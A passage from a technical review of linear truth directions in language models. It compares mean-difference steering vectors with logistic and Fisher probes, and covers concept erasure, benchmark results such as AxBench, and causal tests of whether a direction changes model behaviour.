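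It also doesn't rule out side effects. If a later layer reads the city's fame along (0.6, 0.8), adding Δμ = (2, 0) changes that reading by 1.2, and the model may treat the city as more famous than it is. The edit can also change a confound such as sentence probability. If the true statements are also the more probable ones, a readout of sentence probability predicts truth better than a constant guess does, so the edit is guaranteed to raise that readout too.

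The strongest assumption is that the readout is linear. The layers after the edit are not linear, though a smooth network is approximately linear for a small enough edit. Even then, β can differ between statements, while the theorem concerns a single β for all of them. *TopoSteer* (2026) describes a related problem. If half the pairs of examples differ by (2, 2) and the other half by (2, −2), the mean difference is (2, 0), which matches no pair's difference. The paper suggests looking for such clusters among the pair differences and checking which prompts fall into each, since phrasing templates and topics are common causes.

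### The link to concept erasure

Belrose and colleagues had proved a closely related result in *LEACE* (2023), which aims to erase a concept by editing activations so that no linear predictor of it can beat a constant guess. They proved that this happens exactly when the class averages are equal. For two classes, this follows from the argument above. If Δμ is zero, β·Δμ cannot be positive for any β, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. If Δμ is not zero, a predictor along Δμ can.

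Erasing truth therefore means closing the gap Δμ. LEACE does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two classes, its formula reduces to

h → h − c(h)·Δμ, where c(h) = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) / (Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the activations. Every activation moves along Δμ by an amount that depends on its covariance-adjusted score. The average c(h) differs by exactly 1 between true and false statements, so the subtraction makes the average activations equal. Plain directional ablation along Δμ also makes them equal, but it changes the activations more than necessary. In the two-dimensional example, its mean squared change is 2.69, compared with 1.38 for LEACE.

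*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful when both classes have the same average, because AUROC depends on ranking rather than on a convex loss. Suppose nine in ten true statements score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while all false statements score 0. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. A researcher who has erased a concept should therefore check the ranking too.

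### Mean difference and classifiers on truth

Marks and Tegmark provided early evidence that the mean difference works. In LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, they computed mean differences and trained logistic regression probes on the same activations. The training sets were statements about cities with and without their negations, number comparisons ("x is larger than y") with and without their opposites, and non-factual text ending in a likely or unlikely word. They tested each probe on all the other datasets, including less tidy collections of claims compiled by other researchers.

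In the larger models, the mean difference and logistic regression were about equally good at classifying statements as true or false. With either method, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of Spanish translations correctly in the 13B and 70B models. In the 7B model, the mean difference did worse than logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark used the plain mean difference for these transfer tests and the covariance-adjusted version for held-out statements from the training dataset.

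For the causal test, they gave the model two translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for it to label. They added the direction to the activations over the end of the third statement if it was false, or subtracted it if it was true, and measured how much this changed the difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" (the first minus the second). An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse for true statements. Each cell below gives the effect for false statements first, then for true ones.

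| Training statements | Logistic, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
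| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The mean-difference direction had an average effect of 0.72 across the four factual training sets in the 13B model, compared with 0.24 for logistic regression. In the 70B model the averages were 0.83 and 0.79, so the mean difference had a large advantage only in the 13B model.

The direction in the last row was computed from non-factual text and classified truth badly on several datasets, yet it still moved the 13B model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54. So a strong effect on "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this direction may have had an effect because true translations are also much more probable than false ones.

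The scaling of the vectors also favoured the mean difference. Each vector was scaled so that adding it would raise the average false statement's score, on the probe that supplied the vector, to that of the average true statement. For the mean difference, this gives Δμ itself. For a classifier with weights w, the vector's length is |Δμ| times the cosine of the angle between w and Δμ, so a classifier at 60 degrees to Δμ gets a vector half as long.

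Im and Li's comparison has a similar weakness. They steered a 7B Llama chat model on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as self-awareness. Averaged over the seven, accuracy was 75% with the mean difference, 57% with a classifier's weights and 53% with the first principal component of the differences. They tuned a multiplier for each method but capped it at 3, which may have been too low for the classifier, whose vector was much too short in their illustration.

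Sadeghi and Becker removed this problem by comparing directions at strengths that had equal side effects, measured as KL divergence on unrelated sentences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions, the best of their covariance-adjusted probes shifted the preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as Δμ did. So in these three models, the mean difference's advantage in steering truth does not come only from adding a longer vector. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ.

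### What later work found about truth directions

Later studies mostly questioned whether one truth direction can cover very different tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained to judge a model's answers failed to transfer between very different tasks, and that mixtures of probes did not reliably fix this. Poulis and colleagues found that probes transferred much worse when judging a statement required a few steps of counting or arithmetic. They also review a 2024 study in which probes trained on a single task failed to transfer, but training on more than 40 datasets helped.

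Most of these studies trained classifiers, so they don't show that the mean difference fails in the same way, but it could. If truth shifts activations along different vectors in different tasks, a mean difference computed on one task captures only that task's vector.

### AxBench

AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, extended the comparison from truth to 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It used two layers from each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were responses that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and the rest were the Gemma model's normal responses to unrelated instructions. The detection test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

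For steering, they added each method's vector while the model responded to ten everyday instructions per concept. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five of the instructions and tested it on the other five. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

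The methods included sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. An automated system describes each direction in words, and Wu and colleagues used the direction whose description matched the concept. They also introduced ReFT-r1, which uses gradient descent to train one vector that both detects the concept and steers the model towards it. During training, the vector's dot products with the activations set how strongly it steers, and the loss falls as the steered model gives more probability to the responses containing the concept.

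| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

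The top three detection scores do not differ significantly. They are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Many of the concepts evidently have distinctive vocabulary, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well these methods detect a concept like truth, where true and false statements can contain the same words.

The steering scores separate the methods much more clearly. The linear probe matched the mean difference on detection but had less than half its steering score. Choosing the sparse autoencoder's direction with labelled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve its steering score. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, so a trained direction can improve on it. Training does not guarantee an improvement, though, because the "trained steering vector" in the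 table also came from gradient descent on the probability of the desired responses, and it had the lowest steering score.

In absolute terms, 0.239 out of 2 is a poor score, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better. The mean difference steered better at the earlier of the two layers in each model. In the smaller model, it scored 0.297 at the earlier layer and 0.178 at the later one, although its detection scores at the two layers were almost identical.

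The ranking of sparse autoencoders is still disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench's ratings on material from Stack Exchange to argue that they can outperform simple baselines.

### Why other methods have to beat it

Once the examples, layer and token are fixed, the mean difference has no settings to tune, such as a learning rate, penalty or stopping point. It also has no random start, so the same activations always give the same vector. Computing it takes one run of the model over the statements. Steering with it still requires choosing a strength, as every steering method does.

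Training a direction involves many such choices, and a researcher who tries twenty settings and reports the best one gives the trained direction an advantage unrelated to the method. Comparing it with the mean difference shows whether the extra work improved the result. A fair comparison uses the same examples, layer and tokens for both directions, and either puts the same effort into choosing each direction's strength or sets the strengths so that both have the same side effect on unrelated text. *MAxBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that extends the tests to concepts with more than two values, again includes both the mean difference and ReFT-r1 among its methods.

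A researcher who only wants to change the model's output should also compare the mean-difference direction with a prompt. Prompting easily outperformed it on AxBench, but doesn't show how the model represents the concept.

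## Choosing between the mean difference and a trained classifier

In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference Δμ = (2, 0) ranked a random true statement above a random false one 86% of the time. A different weighting of the two coordinates raises this to 99%. A statement with a first coordinate of 1.2 could be true, or false but about a very famous city. The second coordinate helps to tell these cases apart because it rises with fame but not with truth, yet the mean difference gives it no weight.

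### The Fisher discriminant

A good probe places the class averages far apart compared with the scatter inside each class. For a direction w, the average scores of true and false statements differ by w·Δμ, and the variance of the score within a class is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. The separation in standard deviations is therefore

d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

Multiplying w by a positive number leaves d′ unchanged, so it is enough to hold w·Δμ fixed and minimise the variance. At the minimum, the gradient of the variance, 2Σw, must point along Δμ. Solving for w gives, up to scale,

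w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

The Fisher discriminant is the full form of the covariance-adjusted direction. Its separation, √(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ), is the largest any linear score can reach. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC.

In the example, Σ⁻¹ = [[2.64, −1.81], [−1.81, 1.59]], so Σ⁻¹Δμ = (5.29, −3.61). Scaled to length 1, this is about (0.83, −0.56), which lies 34 degrees from Δμ. Using this direction instead of Δμ raises the separation d′ from 1.54 to 3.25, the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.99, and the accuracy with a midpoint threshold from 78% to 95%.

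The gain comes from almost cancelling the effect of fame on the score. One unit of fame changes the new score by about 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the mean difference scaled to the same length. The direction (0.8, −0.6) would cancel the effect completely, but its d′ is slightly lower, at 3.20, because it loses a little more of the truth signal.

### What happens when the detector is used for steering

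Every activation in the example is a sum of a truth part along (1, 0), a fame part along (0.6, 0.8) and noise. The discriminant can be split in the same way. With one more decimal place,

1.6·(0.826, −0.564) = (1.32, −0.90) = (2, 0) − 1.13·(0.6, 0.8)

Adding this vector to a false statement increases the truth feature as much as adding Δμ does. It also lowers the city's fame by 1.13, more than half of that feature's standard deviation of 2, because the negative second weight that corrects a probe's score for fame subtracts fame when the vector is used for steering.

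The effect on the output depends on how later layers read fame. If a layer uses only the second coordinate, which truth doesn't affect, its reading changes by the whole drop. If it takes the dot product with (0.6, 0.8), its reading changes by almost nothing with this vector and by 1.2 with Δμ. The two vectors therefore have different side effects, and we can't tell from the geometry alone which are worse.

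### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and treated the weights as a map of where the signal came from. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes forward models, which describe how a signal produces the measurements, from backward models, which recover the signal from the measurements. The parameters of a forward model form an activation pattern, and the weights of a backward model form a filter. Haufe and colleagues warned that a filter can give substantial weight to a measurement channel that is statistically independent of the process under study. The second coordinate in the example is such a channel, since it has the same distribution for true and false statements but a weight of −0.56.

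For truth, Δμ is the pattern and the Fisher discriminant is the filter. Haufe and colleagues also gave a way to turn a filter back into a pattern, which is to multiply it by the covariance of the data. Let Σₕ be the covariance of all the activations, both classes together, and let π be the share of true statements. The gap between the class averages adds spread along Δμ, so Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying by w = Σ⁻¹Δμ gives

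Σₕw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)·Δμ

The factor in brackets is a single number, so the result points exactly along Δμ. In the example, Σₕ = [[2.69, 1.92], [1.92, 2.81]] and its product with (5.29, −3.61) is about (7.3, 0).

The conversion also applies to classifiers trained in other ways. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals*, a brain-imaging study, computes the covariance of each measured feature with the classifier's score and divides it by the score's variance. For weights other than the Fisher discriminant's, the result generally differs from Δμ.

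*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a probe's weights to an activation as a "type mismatch", much as Yao and colleagues do, and proposes dual steering instead. This method applies to the activation that the model converts directly into token probabilities. It represents that activation by the probability-weighted average of the tokens' output vectors, adds the probe's weights to that average, and then finds the activation that corresponds to the new average.

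Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, dual steering produces the one that changes the output distribution least, as measured by KL divergence. In Gemma-3-4B, they used a probe for third-person verb forms to steer a sentence that could continue with "maintain". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while ordinary addition also gave considerable probability to the unrelated word "to". The proof doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers usually steer along truth directions.

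### Logistic regression and the ridge penalty

In practice, most trained probes come from logistic regression. It models the probability that a statement is true as

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and chooses w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy. The score w·h + b is then the predicted log-odds, the logarithm of P(true)/P(false).

If the two classes are normally distributed with equal sizes and covariances, the correct log-odds are ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m), where m is the midpoint between the class means. This is linear in h because the quadratic terms are the same for both classes and cancel. Given enough such data, logistic regression therefore finds the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ.

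With few examples, a probe can usually separate its training set perfectly, as shown earlier, and the loss then has no minimum. A statement that scores 2 on the correct side contributes 0.127 to the loss. Doubling w and b reduces this to 0.018, and doubling them again reduces it further, so the weights grow without limit.

As the weights grow, the direction of w also changes. A statement with a large correct score s contributes about e^−s to the loss, so one that scores 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one that scores 20. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the statements closest to the boundary, so w drifts towards the widest-margin direction, which leaves the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest statements. A few borderline statements then determine the direction, whereas every statement contributes equally to its class average in Δμ.

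A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, where λ sets the strength, and this keeps w from growing without limit. A weak penalty leaves the direction close to the widest-margin one, which depends mainly on borderline statements. A very strong penalty keeps w near zero, where all statements affect the loss about equally, and with classes of equal size the solution approaches Δμ/(4λ).

The penalty depends on the units of each activation entry, so researchers often divide every entry by its standard deviation before training and convert the weights back afterwards. A strong penalty then gives Δμ with each entry divided by the variance of the corresponding activation entry, rather than Δμ itself.

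*RAPTOR* measured how much tuning the penalty λ improves accuracy. For six models and six datasets, it chose λ separately at each layer by accuracy on validation data. At the best layer, the tuned probes averaged 86.6% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for logistic regression with a fixed penalty and 82.7% for the mean difference with a midpoint threshold. The gap between the tuned probe and the mean difference depended on the task. On true and false statements about cities, the mean difference was at most 1.6 percentage points behind and was slightly ahead in two models. On sarcasm, it was 4 to 8 points behind.

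Tuning also made the directions more stable. In three of the models, *RAPTOR* repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the data, recomputed each direction and measured the cosine similarity between the results. Averaged over layers, the median similarity was 0.90 for tuned probes and 0.81 for probes with the fixed penalty, though mean differences were more stable than either. Tuning might have narrowed the large advantage that mean differences had in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, which used a fixed penalty and did not choose layers to suit the probe. In a second model, the gap on English text was already smaller, with agreement between halves of 0.877 for mean differences and 0.676 for probe weights.

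### A family of directions between the two

Most comparisons of probing and steering use only two directions, a trained probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker examined the range between them. Their family of directions is

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix and each direction has length 1. This λ acts on the covariance matrix rather than on a classifier's loss, but it also leads to Δμ when it is large. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-dimensional example, τ = (1.69 + 2.81)/2 = 2.25, and the family looks like this:

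| λ | Angle from Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | 34° | 0.99 |
| τ | 21° | 0.96 |
| 10τ | 4° | 0.88 |
| Very large (mean difference) | 0° | 0.86 |

Here any λ above zero makes detection worse, because the example assumes that Σ is known exactly. With real activations, a moderate λ is necessary. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but Sadeghi and Becker estimated Σ for truth from only 2,944 answers, so their estimate has no inverse. As λ approaches zero, the formula keeps only the part of Δμ in directions along which training examples of the same class do not vary.

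They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer about 44% of the way through the network. For truth, they used the questions in TruthfulQA, each followed by a true or false answer. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They computed the directions on half of the questions or reviews and tested them on the rest.

Truth steering was measured by how much the true answer's log-likelihood rose relative to that of the best false answer. For sentiment, the model received the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the measure was the log-odds of a positive rather than a negative next word.

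To hold side effects equal, Sadeghi and Becker gave every direction the same limit on average KL divergence in the next-token distribution, measured on 200 Wikipedia sentences. They set this limit to the divergence that Δμ caused when the added vector was a tenth as long as the activation, or a hundredth as long in Gemma. The limits were between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, so the interventions were small. For truth, Δμ raised the log-likelihood margin by 0.33 to 0.60 nats at this level, which multiplies the odds of the true answer over the best false one by about 1.4 to 1.8.

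Detection was best near λ = τ for both concepts in all three models. Directions there gave the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering was best much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives each effect as a multiple of the effect of Δμ at the same budget. The first number in each pair comes from the main experiment, and the second from a control that matched the texts for probing and steering.

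| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect of the best λ, on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truth, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truth, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
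| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

In the main experiment, the effects for truth at λ = τ were the 21–64% mentioned earlier. No intermediate direction for truth in that experiment improved on Δμ by the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance, although the largest improvement, 9.6% in Qwen, came close. Gemma's mean difference for truth had an AUROC of only 0.596, so a researcher judging it by detection alone would have discarded it, yet it moved the model's preference about as far as Qwen's did.

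A simple calculation explains much of this pattern. It assumes that only the component of a push along Δμ affects the answer. The best detectors had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, which puts them 63 to 76 degrees away, far more than in the two-dimensional example. The budget allowed pushes along these detectors to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as pushes along Δμ, so their component along Δμ was still smaller. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six cases. It also predicted the size of the effect well for truth in Llama and Qwen, but its prediction was too low for Gemma, where other components of the push evidently contributed.

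#### The exception for sentiment

Sentiment looked different at first because the best detector steered about as well as Δμ (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better on fresh data. But the directions came from activations after the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ then steered only 22–54% as strongly as Δμ.

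Matching the texts didn't always favour the mean difference. For truth in Gemma, matching meant removing an instruction from the prompt, which cut the effect of Δμ from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. A direction at λ = τ then steered better than Δμ. Steering still peaked closer to Δμ than detection did, as it did in the other five cases with matched texts.

#### Other layers, strengths and operations

The same ordering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truth at layer 4 of Llama, where Δμ did not steer at all. The best ranges for detection and steering were fully separate in 55 of the 59, although the rule for counting a success allowed them to overlap. Changing the side-effect budget barely affected the ordering. The best steering direction was always at 3τ or beyond, for budgets from a quarter of the original to four times the original.

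Whether an intermediate direction beats Δμ is much less clear. At layer 20 of Qwen, a direction at 10τ moved the truth margin by 0.30 nats, compared with 0.13 for Δμ. Intermediate directions for truth also did better when activations were rotated towards a direction instead of having it added to them, but the set-up may have given the intermediate directions stronger pushes on the test questions. An intermediate λ is worth trying, but the best value differs between experiments.

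#### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker tested a third concept, whether the model knows the answer, on 4,000 trivia questions, labelling each by whether the model answered correctly in any of six attempts. Steering along Δμ towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had repeated the same wrong answer in at least four of five samples. The best detector steered 73–100% as strongly as Δμ, so the difference between probing and steering was less clear than for truth.

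They then used the two directions together, steering along Δμ only on questions that the detector flagged. For a fair comparison, they also steered on every question, reducing the strength until both methods lost the same number of correct answers. Selective steering raised abstention on the inconsistent errors more in all three models, by 29 points versus 25 in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen, and 17 versus 15 in Gemma.

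### Moving directions between models

Two models have activation spaces with different axes and often different numbers of dimensions, so a direction from model A cannot be used directly in model B. Sadeghi and Becker ran both models on neutral text and fitted a linear map M that predicts B's activations from A's, and another, N, that predicts A's from B's. A steering vector δ is a movement in A's space, so it becomes Mδ in B. A probe w scores A's activations, which N predicts from B's. For an activation h in B, the score is w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h, so the probe becomes Nᵀw in B. Steering vectors and probes need separate conversion rules because of the difference between them that Yao and colleagues described.

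The choice of rule mattered most for probes transferred to Gemma. With the steering rule, they kept at most 17% of the above-chance performance (AUROC minus 0.5) of Gemma's own probes, compared with 86–91% with the correct rule. For example, a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.87 keeps about 80% of the above-chance performance of a native probe with an AUROC of 0.96.

Across all model pairs and both concepts, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the native probe's above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the native steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that probes used for detection transfer between models more reliably than mean differences used for steering.

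The evidence for that is modest, though. The twelve comparisons reuse the same three models, and nine were inconclusive under the criteria set beforehand. AUROC also changes little near its maximum. The probes kept 65–79% when measured by d′, and their lead held in nine of the twelve comparisons. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral text, so part of the lost steering effect may come from the maps rather than from a real difference between the models.

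### When the choice matters little, and when the mean difference fails

Sometimes a classifier finds nearly the same direction as the mean difference. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared logistic and mean-difference directions using activations averaged over whole responses. For compassionate versus dismissive responses, their cosine similarity averaged 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honest versus dishonest responses, it averaged 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

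Herbster and colleagues attribute the low cosine similarity to greater overlap between honest and dishonest responses in Qwen, which makes the classifier rotate its boundary to improve accuracy. They suggest that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases. Their reasoning supports that choice for detection, but Sadeghi and Becker's truth results mostly favor the mean difference for steering. The cosine similarity alone doesn't show which direction steers better.

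A dataset that separates well along one direction may not separate well along another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets, each with 500 positive and 500 negative training examples. Datasets that separated well along the mean difference usually also separated well along the logistic regression direction. But separation along the mean difference had no significant correlation with separation along the Fisher discriminant, which suggests that a direction adjusted for covariance can rely on quite different information.

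The mean difference can also steer badly. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) steered an image generator towards pictures of a kuvasz, a large white dog. When they steered with the difference between the average kuvasz activation and the overall average, a separate classifier recognised only 6.2% of the images as a kuvasz, and many showed the same standing profile. Steering with a direction taken from the gradients of a trained nonlinear classifier raised this to 30.5% and produced more varied poses.

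In a simplified model with normally distributed classes, that classifier's direction reduces to Σ⁻¹Δμ, so here a direction close to the detector steered better. The result covers a single class in an image model, and the comparison did not equalise side effects, so it is weak evidence about truth in language models. It does not contradict the worst-case theorem, which guarantees only the sign of the mean difference's effect on a linear readout, not its size.

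### Choosing by use

To detect truth, the researcher should either train a logistic probe with a ridge penalty or compute (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, starting from λ = τ. Either way, the researcher should choose the penalty using facts kept out of the final test, and report results for the mean difference as well. On simple statements at a well-chosen layer, the mean difference may detect truth almost as well. If so, it is the better choice because it is more stable and has nothing to tune.

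To change the model's answers, the researcher should start with Δμ, computed from the same prompt wording and token position that the steering will use. Directions at 10τ and 100τ are also easy to try, but one of them should replace Δμ only if it steers better on new facts by a margin fixed in advance, with equal side effects. If all of these directions are too weak, the researcher can train one directly on its effects.

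To intervene only on some inputs, the researcher needs both the trained probe, to decide when to steer, and the mean difference Δμ, to do the steering. To describe how the model represents truth, the researcher should use Δμ or first convert the probe's weights into a pattern, since a large weight may only be cancelling a signal unrelated to truth.

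## Testing whether the direction changes what the model does

A direction can separate true from false statements perfectly and still have no influence on the model's answers. To test for influence, researchers add the direction to the activations and check for the intended change (sufficiency), then ablate it and check whether the behaviour disappears (necessity). Both tests also require measuring how much the intervention affects the model on unrelated text and how much random directions change the same answers.

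### Adding the direction

To test a truth direction, the researcher can ask the model whether a new statement is correct while adding the direction to the model's activations at several strengths, some of them negative. The log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are a better measure than the answer itself because they show shifts too small to change it. The log-odds should rise steadily with strength over some range. A change at a single strength is weak evidence, since almost any vector changes the output if it is long enough.

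Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris and measured how much this raised the probability of words like "Eiffel" relative to words for a paired concept such as Tokyo. In the Qwen3 models, the effect rose with strength, peaked, and then fell as stronger steering degraded the output. Like Sadeghi and Becker, they set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, because adding the raw mean difference displaced activations by 12% to 27% of their length, depending on the model.

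One study counted a concept as steerable only if its direction made the model favour that concept's words, the paired concept's direction had the opposite effect, and random directions had neither effect. With a hand-picked layer and strength, 25% to 88% of eight concepts passed in five Qwen3 models. In a test with 24 concepts, where the layer and strength were chosen on some concepts and tested on others, 71% to 100% passed. Failure at one layer and strength is therefore poor evidence that a direction has no effect.

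A successful intervention shows that the direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses it. The direction may also just promote the word "Yes". Asking "Is this statement false?" tests for this, because adding a truth direction should then lower the log-odds of "Yes", while adding a "Yes" direction should still raise them. Other confounds are harder to exclude, as Marks and Tegmark's experiment with a direction built from likely and unlikely text showed.

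### Removing it

If the model distinguishes true from false statements just as well after ablation, it does not depend on that direction alone. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) traces this kind of test to amnesic probing, a 2021 method that erases a property from the activations and checks whether the model's predictions change.

A null result is hard to interpret because the model may also encode the same information along another direction and use that instead. Even ablating the tested direction at every layer would not remove that copy.

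A positive result can mislead too, because ablation sets the component to zero, and zero may not be neutral. Suppose true statements average 5 along r and false ones average 3. Ablation moves both to 0, which is below even the false average. The model might then answer "No" to everything because the activations now resemble those of extremely false statements. Setting the component to 4, the midpoint, removes the difference between the classes without this shift. It also helps to measure how well the log-odds still separate true from false statements, rather than counting how many "Yes" answers disappear.

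### Side effects and random directions

Khorasani and colleagues score an intervention on completeness (whether the target property changes as intended) and selectivity (whether other properties stay the same). They combine the two in a harmonic mean, so an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 gets 0.64.

For a truth direction, the simplest check of specificity is the average KL divergence on neutral text, such as Sadeghi and Becker's Wikipedia sentences. This average can be low even if steering changes the model's output a lot on a few inputs, and encyclopedia text contains few questions. The neutral set should therefore include yes-or-no questions unrelated to truth, such as "Does this sentence mention a city?" If steering also pushes the answers to these questions towards "Yes", the direction is not specific to truth.

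Adding random vectors to an activation shows how much any push of the same size would change the output. Most studies match the random vectors to the concept vector by length, which makes the comparison too easy, because a random vector mostly misses the directions that affect the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how sensitive the outputs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were to small changes in an activation. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions, and these directions varied with the text.

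Mean-difference directions had 90% more effect on the output, of whatever kind, than random directions of equal length. For a small push of length a along a direction with sensitivity s,

KL ≈ ½(a·s)²

so a random vector must be roughly 1.9 times as long as the mean-difference vector to cause the same divergence. Matching by KL divergence gives the random directions a fair chance to change the answer.

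A direction with no special effect has a 1 in 2 chance of beating a single random direction, but only a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99 of them. Comparing against random directions still won't reveal a confound, because they are unlikely to align with sentence probability or any other plausible alternative. The researcher can test those alternatives directly, for example by steering with the mean difference between likely and unlikely sentences at the same KL divergence. A mean difference computed from shuffled truth labels is another useful comparison, since it reflects how real activations vary.

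### The study of divergent response modes

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applied the sufficiency and necessity tests to Llama-3.3-70B. The prompts were 100 everyday requests with a mildly unsuitable tone or emphasis, similar to asking for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model asked a clarifying question in response to 42 and answered the other 58. A panel of language models labelled the responses.

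A logistic probe used the activation just before the response to predict which kind of response the model would give, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 (0.5 is chance). The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written the responses. Much of the first probe's success could therefore come from how ambiguous the prompts were. Only an intervention could show whether the direction affected the response.

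Jalal-Kamali computed a mean difference at layer 40 of 80 from half the prompts, then added it at every token while the model responded to the other half.

| Length of added vector | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The steady rise is good evidence that pushing along the direction is enough to change what the model does. The typical activation at this layer had a length of 12.1, so the strongest pushes were as long as the activation. The responses stayed fluent even at those strengths, but the results at −3 and 3 are more informative about how the model normally works.

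For the necessity test, Jalal-Kamali ablated the direction at all 80 layers, then swapped the two halves and repeated the experiment. The table gives the number of clarifying questions among 50 responses.

| Test prompts | No intervention | Direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second half | 23 | 5 | 23 |

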